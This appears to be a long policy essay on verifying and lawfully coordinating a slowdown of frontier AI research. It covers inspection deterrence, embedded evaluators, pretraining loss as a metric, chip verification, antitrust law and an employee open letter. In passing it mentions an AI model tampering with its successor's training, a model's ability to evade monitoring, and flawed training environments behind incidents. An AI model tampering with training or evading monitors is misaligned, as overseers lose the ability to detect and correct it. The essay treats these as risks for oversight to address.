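Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat. Suppose that secretly racing gains a lab G if nobody notices and costs it D if somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. If c is the chance of getting caught, a lab that cheats can expect

(1 − c)G − cD

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

c > G/(G + D)

If the prize G is 3 and the penalty D is 1, the chance of detection must exceed 75%. If automated research raises G to 9 and D stays the same, the chance must exceed 90%. A harsher penalty can make up for weaker inspection. With G still at 9, raising D to 3 lowers the required chance to 75%, and raising D to 9 lowers it to 50%.

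Inspectors also have to catch cheating in time. If they have a 20% chance of noticing it each month, they have only about a 50% chance of catching it within three months, and don't pass 75% until the seventh. Some of the leading labs are only about six weeks apart, so a lab that cheats could take the lead long before then.

Inspectors can also be too suspicious. If they falsely accuse an honest lab, the others might resume racing even though nobody cheated. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest lab in 10% of reviews. If five honest labs each go through one review, there is a 41% chance that at least one is falsely accused.

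### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators are the most direct way to get evidence from inside a lab. Before Anthropic promised to admit them in September, METR had reviewed its risk reports on much weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

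The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware and desks. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and the company can't veto the risk analysis they publish. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still make them redact certain sensitive findings.

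People with that kind of access could check much of what a pacing agreement would cover, such as which models the researchers use and when a large training run starts. But six people can't watch every agent in the company, so they would depend on its logs and on what its staff tell them. A lab that wanted to mislead them could move sensitive work to a contractor they never visit, or describe capability research as safety research. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help because evaluators could run them every month and see whether the results had changed.

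Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR gets access and free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and received an offer. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

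### What METR could establish

METR's November assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, is the closest thing so far to a trial inspection. Although METR wasn't testing whether Anthropic had slowed down, such a test would need much the same evidence. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica points out that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

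Even this limited access revealed uncertainty that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report had left out. The company had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its best estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two.

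In the spring, an outside reviewer, METR, had found a smaller problem. Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and judged the report's own argument inadequate. Both episodes show why rivals shouldn't rely on a lab's own summary of its progress, though neither shows that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone.

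The assessment also shows how hard it would be to detect a modest slowdown. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic could have been going a fifth slower or a third faster than the estimate and still been within that interval. Evaluators with better data might narrow the interval, but the assessment took eleven weeks, nearly twice Anthropic's lead over Google in October.

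Midway through the inspection, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the result was bad for Anthropic. But a pacing agreement might depend on this split, and if inspected companies can cancel checks, they can cancel the ones they expect to fail.

### Evidence that would help a rival

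Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

To prove that its algorithms were improving more slowly, a lab might have to show which changes to its training had worked and how much computing power each had saved. A trailing lab could use the same information to skip months of failed experiments. The evidence that reassured the other members of an agreement could therefore help a lab outside it catch up sooner, reducing the time the agreement gained.

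As a partial remedy, METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Outsiders still can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or conceals a broken promise, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI has worked with METR too, and might accept its word about Anthropic. A Chinese lab such as Moonshot has less reason to, because METR belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute. An agreement that included Moonshot would probably need both American and Chinese inspectors, and each government would worry about what the other's inspectors were learning.

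### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei's November essay proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One is a waiting period during which a lab may not use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. The wait could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. If a new generation would otherwise arrive every sixteen weeks, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to at most about 29 weeks, cutting the pace by up to 45%.

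An evaluator would have to check when training ended and when researchers first used the model. Both dates should appear in the lab's records, but a lab could blur them. It might keep making small adjustments to a model and claim that training hadn't finished, while its researchers worked with an early version. Or it might assign the new model to product engineering and let the research teams use the tools the model wrote. The rule would need to cover unfinished models, and an evaluator would need logs of what the new model did throughout the company.

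The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to add the condition that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Rivals, academics and governments could then test any model that a lab was allowed to use for research. They still couldn't see how the lab was using it, but they would know roughly how capable the lab's automated researchers were, which is much more than they know now. Brinton made a similar proposal a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*. He calculated that between late February and late September, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The wider frontier has recently advanced at 14 points a year, so that lead is about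 four months of progress.

Patel expects the gap to grow, because preparing a model for the public takes work that does nothing for a lab's own research. He also argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor, because monitors that can't catch it helping a stranger make a bioweapon can't be trusted to catch it tampering with the next model's training. This argument is strong when the danger comes from the model itself, but weaker when it comes from the user, because a lab can vet its own researchers in ways it can't vet millions of customers.

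The rule might also push labs to release models too early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that its incentives would be too perverse. A lab that had to wait 90 days after a release to begin its next round of research would have a reason to rush the safety work before that release. It could also technically comply by charging so much for the model that hardly anyone used it, or by releasing a weakened version. Patel would let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so the public might be unable to test the ability that matters most.

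Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, suggested a different restriction in a June thread quoted by Willison (2026). The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. "By definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance," he wrote. He added that he doesn't want to slow self-improvement himself, and was describing what a lab that does should do.

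Under Howard's definition, the frontier could still advance. If the leading model scores 100 and a rival's scores 99, the rival could use the leader's model to build one that scores 102, and the rule would then apply to the rival instead. The rule would keep the labs closer together, which Howard wants, but in Gan's and Armstrong's models a closer race is often more dangerous. It would also reward a lab for hiding its best model, since a lab that came second in the public ranking could use any model it liked.

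### Can perplexity show who has slowed?

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish a measurement that doesn't depend on which models they release. In pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. To test it, researchers give it N tokens of text it has not seen, and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

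loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the actual token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's trend since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more. He proposes that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that no lab cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached an agreed milestone.

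Pretraining loss can show a change in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year. In perplexity, that is an improvement of about 2% a year, then about 14%. The newer rate is based on models from less than a year, and OpenAI measured all the models on text from its own codebase. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the test, and it would overstate the progress of a model that had improved mainly at code.

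Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer responded "in kind" with his own company's curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss a far better guide to capability than total training compute, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The most basic is that it misses reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give his figures for four OpenAI models:

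| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable.

The second problem Kaplan raises is that a lab can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model, whereas the usual worry about benchmarks is that labs will make their results look better. A lab could, for example, hold back text that resembles the test, record the loss, and then train on that text. The third problem is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and some evidence suggests that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

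Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these measures would be harder to fake, but the research speedup is difficult to measure, and METR spent eleven weeks trying to estimate it.

Mowshowitz notes that nobody can compare the labs' loss figures directly until every lab uses the same unseen text. An outside body could keep that text secret and have evaluators run each lab's models on it. Until then, the shape of each lab's loss curve is still informative, to trailing labs as well as to partners. If OpenAI's loss fell suddenly, everyone else would know that a better way to pretrain models exists, even if they didn't know what it was.

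So far, this exchange is the clearest case of one lab's openness leading to another's. OpenAI went first, without conditions, and Anthropic followed within two weeks. Each gave up some secrecy, but neither has agreed to a limit.

### Checking how labs use their chips

An agreement could also limit the computing power that a lab gives to automated research. Computing power is easier to measure than research ideas, but a limit on the size of training runs alone would miss a lot of progress. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from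 using computing power more efficiently, not from using more of it.

A cap on the computing power that runs AI researchers would be more targeted, but a lab could partly get around it. If a lab splits 100 units of computing power equally between AI researchers and their experiments, its algorithmic progress under Cotra's square-root formula is √(50 × 50), or 50. If an agreement halves the researchers' share, the lab can move the other 25 units to experiments and still make √(25 × 75), or about 43. Halving the AI labour would slow the research by only 13%, so the cap would need to cover experiments as well.

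Researchers have worked on ways to check such limits without relying on the lab's word. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The lab would later give an inspector a record of its training runs, and the inspector would check that the record explained the fingerprints and rerun small parts of the training. This works well for large runs. If a secret run used 1,000 of a lab's 100,000 chips, an inspector who checked 300 chips at random during the run would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000.

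A lab might also claim that its chips were only running models for customers. *DiFR* (2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, describes a way to test part of that claim. A checker reruns a sample of a model's answers on a trusted computer and measures how much the results differ, allowing for rounding differences between chips. In the paper's tests, the method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself within about 300 tokens of output. Inspectors could use it to confirm that a group of chips was running the model the lab had declared, and had not switched to training.

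Automated research is harder to separate out, because an AI agent designing the next Claude uses the same kind of computation as one fixing a customer's website, and only the task differs. Customers could also be doing AI research themselves. To measure automated research, somebody would have to read the agents' work, or have another AI model sort it and report only the totals. This would expose research secrets and customers' private data to whoever ran the check.

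Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because a country can't let foreigners study its warheads to confirm that they are real. In a joint project that began in 2007, British and Norwegian scientists developed a detector that measures an object's radiation but shows the inspector only a green or red light. A comparable device in a data centre could report whether research had stayed below its cap, without revealing what the research was. Both sides would first have to examine the device closely enough to trust its readings.

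*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI development, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Most of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. Embedded evaluators are therefore more important in the near term, since the labs could admit them now.

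Several imperfect checks could be enough if they fail for different reasons. Four independent checks that each catch half of all cheats would together catch about 94%, which would deter a lab even when G is 9 and D is 1. They would catch fewer if they all relied on logs that the lab kept itself.

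## May competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Even if labs could verify one another's restraint, agreeing to it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US antitrust (competition) law, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". If all the bakers in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price rises just as if they had agreed to raise it. Courts therefore treat agreements between rivals to limit output much as they treat price fixing.

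Taken literally, the act would forbid almost every contract, since a baker who promises today's loaves to one café can't sell them to another. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the good they do for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the defendants can't excuse it by showing that it did some good.

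Losing such a case is expensive. The Justice Department can prosecute per se offences as crimes, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If a joint slowdown made AI subscriptions worth $2 a month less to each of 50 million Americans for six months, they would lose $600 million and the labs would owe $1.8 billion. Each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum, so one lab might have to pay it all.

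Antitrust law would also make a slowdown agreement harder to enforce. Courts don't enforce illegal contracts, so a lab couldn't sue a rival that broke the agreement. Under the Justice Department's leniency policy, the first member of a cartel to report it can escape prosecution, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others do.

### How a pause might look to a court

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to the pause that Anthropic discussed in its June essay. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure, and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. In form, it is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it as a plain limit on output, the agreement would be illegal per se.

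Felstead relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that output limits between competitors are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court made an exception for the colleges and applied the rule of reason, because teams have to agree on some rules before they can play each other, but it still struck down their limits on televised football. Labs would struggle to use the same exception, because they can build models without agreeing on anything.

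The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme from *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until somebody has investigated and reduced the danger.

A lab that decides for itself whether to pause faces little legal risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. A formal contract between labs to pause is much riskier. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. A court could infer an agreement between the labs if each signed because it knew its rivals were signing too.

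Felstead points out that the features of an agreement that would let the labs rely on one another, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement existed and what its terms were.

### From shared findings to a shared speed limit

Labs can cooperate on safety without limiting output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists options including reporting incidents to one another, pooling computing power for safety tests and pausing development. The table ranks four kinds of agreement from safest to riskiest.

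| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Revealing prices, release dates or research plans |
| Common testing standards | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Tests that shut out smaller rivals |
| Joint delay of releases | Possibly illegal per se | No specific danger behind it and no end date |
| Joint cap on research speed | Probably illegal per se | Covering every leading lab for years |

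In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, using ones that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have limited themselves to public models for fear of regulators. The loss curves that both companies have published are also fairly safe legally. Each company decided for itself to publish, and customers could read the figures too, so this looks better than a private exchange of the same data would.

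Testing standards become legally risky when companies use them against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards meeting with their own voters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court held that this was not lobbying protected from antitrust liability. A safety test that only the five richest labs could afford might lead to a similar lawsuit.

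A release delay holds back finished products, but it can end when someone fixes a particular fault. A cap on research speed has no such natural end, and labs would have to exchange some of their most sensitive information to enforce it. The Justice Department has challenged an agreement about research before. In 1969 it accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing not to compete in developing them, and the companies settled. That case concerned slowing a safety technology, whereas the labs would be slowing something they consider dangerous, but both involve rivals agreeing not to outdo one another in research.

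### Why a safety purpose is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy" behind the Sherman Act. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that an industry couldn't ask judges to decide otherwise. Labs that defended a pause by saying that competition in AI is too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

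*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that some Supreme Court opinions have allowed the more lenient rule of reason for professional standards that would otherwise be illegal per se. But the National Society of Professional Engineers, which also represented a profession, lost its case before the Court.

Giving the agreement a friendlier name wouldn't help the labs much either. American Airlines described its alliance with JetBlue as a joint venture, but a federal appeals court examined the agreement's effects. Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025* reports that the alliance had reduced output without benefiting competition.

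The labs' best reply is that AI can harm people outside the market. The client can sue if an engineer's bridge collapses, but an AI catastrophe could mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from a lab, and competition for customers does little to protect them. For this reason, Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by tests. That argument helps a temporary release delay more than a permanent limit on the pace of development, and a lab would have to risk years of litigation to find out whether a court accepts it.

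### Ways round the rule

Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. They would have to describe their plan in detail and wait for an answer, often for months. In 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within seven days, so the process can be quick when officials want it to be. But a favourable letter wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

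Congress could stop them by passing an exemption. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that joint research is judged under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses, but Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a new bill on 23 July 2026. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped to shape the bill, explains that it would protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. The bill covers six kinds of risk, including AI that improves itself in a way that threatens human oversight or critical infrastructure.

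The labs would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to address one of those risks. A three-week delay to fix a dangerous model could meet these conditions. A general speed limit would be harder to defend, because it would also protect the leading labs from being overtaken, and a plaintiff would say that this was part of its purpose.

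A law that required every lab to stop at a certain capability, or made a speed limit a condition of a licence to train large models, would avoid the antitrust problem because the labs would need no agreement with one another. Informal approval from officials, even at the White House, would not make a private speed limit lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices, and the Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would give them no immunity.

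The Defense Production Act offers another route that doesn't need a new law. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow the rules a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies during the pandemic. It is doubtful whether slower AI research would count as national defence, and the attorney general would have to approve the agreement.

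Labs may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two 1960s Supreme Court cases, companies that jointly petition the government are immune from antitrust claims over the petition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption* argues that courts should overrule the doctrine, but for now it protects even self-interested lobbying.

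The protection ends if the labs slow down together to put pressure on Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though the lawyers were seeking a change in the law and many people thought their fees were too low.

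Finally, each lab can slow down on its own and hope that others follow. Rivals may lawfully watch one another and make the same decision, as petrol stations on opposite corners often do, as long as they don't agree on it. But publicly inviting rivals to coordinate carries some legal risk. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, an advertising company, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two could end a price war. A lab that publishes the exact slowdown it would accept from its rivals is easier to trust than one that speaks vaguely, but its statement is also more similar to the one Valassis made.

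### The first lawsuit and the agencies' response

Customers have already sued over the September statements. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers filed a proposed class action in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the other companies' leaders accepted Amodei's proposal by endorsing it, and that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption.

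On these facts, the claim looks weak. Nobody has identified an agreed speed or starting date, and METR found that Anthropic was still accelerating in October. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI company employees, but it asked the government to act, so it looks like protected petitioning. Still, the case shows that labs can be sued on weak evidence of an agreement, even if the federal agencies don't act.

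The agencies seemed open to clearer rules in early 2026. They had withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. On 23 February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Several groups, including the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), asked for the guidelines to cover AI safety. But in April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

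Amodei got a colder response when his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Giving his personal opinion, he worried that the regulations would keep new companies out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing.

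Congress was divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

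### Would Europe allow it?

An American exemption wouldn't protect labs from the law in other places where they sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit production or "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for an agreement of this kind. They and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the others.

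European law allows agreements whose benefits outweigh their harm, provided they meet four conditions. They must improve products or promote progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave some real competition. A joint safety project among a few labs might qualify. An agreement to slow down would have trouble meeting the last condition, because it gains much time only if nearly every lab near the frontier joins.

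A separate EU exemption covers joint research because companies with complementary skills can achieve more together, so it doesn't help rivals who want to slow down. Legislation such as the AI Act is the safer route in Europe too, because it binds the labs without any agreement between them. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids rivals to restrict the development of new technology, so a pact that included Moonshot would probably need approval from Beijing.

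### Obstacle or excuse?

The best evidence that antitrust law holds labs back is that it has kept them from cooperating even in their own interest. American labs would all gain by stopping Chinese companies from distilling their models. Yet Chris Meserole, who runs the labs' joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns. If the law can prevent a discussion that would make every member money, it can probably also prevent one about slowing down, which would cost them money. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that such harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that companies never start.

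Critics argue that the labs are using the law to ask for a favour. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. In March, a White House official said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" that kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). An exemption could let those five agree to stop trying to overtake one another. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that labs needn't wait for an exemption or legislation before giving the public more confidence in their safety.

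Altman is right about the smaller steps. Antitrust law doesn't stop a lab from admitting evaluators, publishing its safety findings or delaying its own model, so it is a poor excuse for not doing so. It is a real obstacle to a joint limit on the pace of development, and a sensible company lawyer would advise against signing one today. But removing that obstacle wouldn't by itself produce an agreement, because a lab that expects to gain by racing would still race if agreeing to slow down were legal.

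The labs could find out how much of an obstacle antitrust law is by drafting a short, specific pause and asking the Justice Department to review it. If the department approved, they would have one less reason not to sign, though customers could still sue. If it refused, Congress would know exactly which agreement the labs wanted it to permit.

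## What have employees signed, and what did it change?

Today's antitrust law makes it risky for rival labs to agree to slow down, but their employees can petition the government together. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its capabilities could grow too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

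Nobody who signed promised to stop work or asked any lab to slow down yet. They also didn't specify what the tools would be, how dangerous AI would have to become before anyone used them, or who would decide.

Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so it wasn't purely a message from staff to their bosses. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

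### Who signed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day and 1,171 soon afterwards. By 30 July it had 1,273, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). Willison reports 1,324 in early August, by which time Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence had signed.

Many of the signatories run research at their companies. They include Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, signed, as did Meta's chief scientist. xAI was the only leading American lab missing.

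The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures on the first evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

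These shares are rough. The staff totals include recruiters and salespeople, and Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. The share for Google DeepMind is probably too high because some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google.

Signing was also easier at some companies than at others. An Anthropic engineer who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg criticised talk of doom on the first day of signing, so the 62 people there who signed that day probably needed more courage. In *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the first day's list, the GitHub user akrolsmir counted 267 anonymous signatures, almost a quarter of the total.

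Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied that the companies "could just stop", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. That is a fair challenge to Amodei, who can cancel a training run, but most of the people who signed can't.

### Why a cheap statement can still matter

John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Whether two labs race can depend on these further levels of knowledge.

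Suppose Labs A and B would each rather pace if the other did, and each has correctly guessed this about the other. In the assurance game, a lab should pace only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. But A thinks there is a 50% chance that B still believes A will race no matter what, in which case B would race. So A can't be more than 50% sure that B will pace, and it races. If B has the same doubt about A, both race, even though each knows the other would prefer not to.

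A public list can remove this doubt, because everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe gives the example of Apple, which introduced the Macintosh with an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. A new kind of computer is more useful if many other people buy it, and each viewer knew that millions of others were watching.

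Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer who signed the letter, thinks coordination becomes possible once people at each lab, in China as well as the United States, see that people at the other labs also want to slow down. The letter fell well short of showing that, since 1,116 of its first 1,134 signatures came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only 18 came from elsewhere.

Executives can sign a letter they don't mean, and may have reason to mislead rivals, so OpenAI learns little from Amodei's signature that it hadn't learned from his other statements. An ordinary engineer's signature is somewhat better evidence, since engineers don't usually sign letters to do that. The letter may also have been useful inside each lab, where colleagues who privately worry about the pace have little reason to deceive one another and would want to know how many others feel the same.

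However, the signatories made fairly little about their views common knowledge. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed without believing that the current pace is dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because the world might soon need an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Both want the option of slowing down, but a rival who sees only their names can't tell which of them is close to wanting to use it.

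Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought far fewer people would have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. He is probably right, but vaguer wording also makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signer would support.

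### What followed, and what the letter caused

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately, and neither had to change its position to do so. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for the option of a coordinated slowdown, and the following week OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body with the power to coordinate one, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

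The letter's influence is easier to see in the language people used. "Pause" and "slowdown" had been the common terms, and many people who would not support a pause could support "pacing". By September, Amodei was calling his own plan *We Must Pace the Frontier*, nearly the letter's title. This doesn't prove that employees persuaded executives, because Amodei had signed the letter and OpenAI had helped write it.

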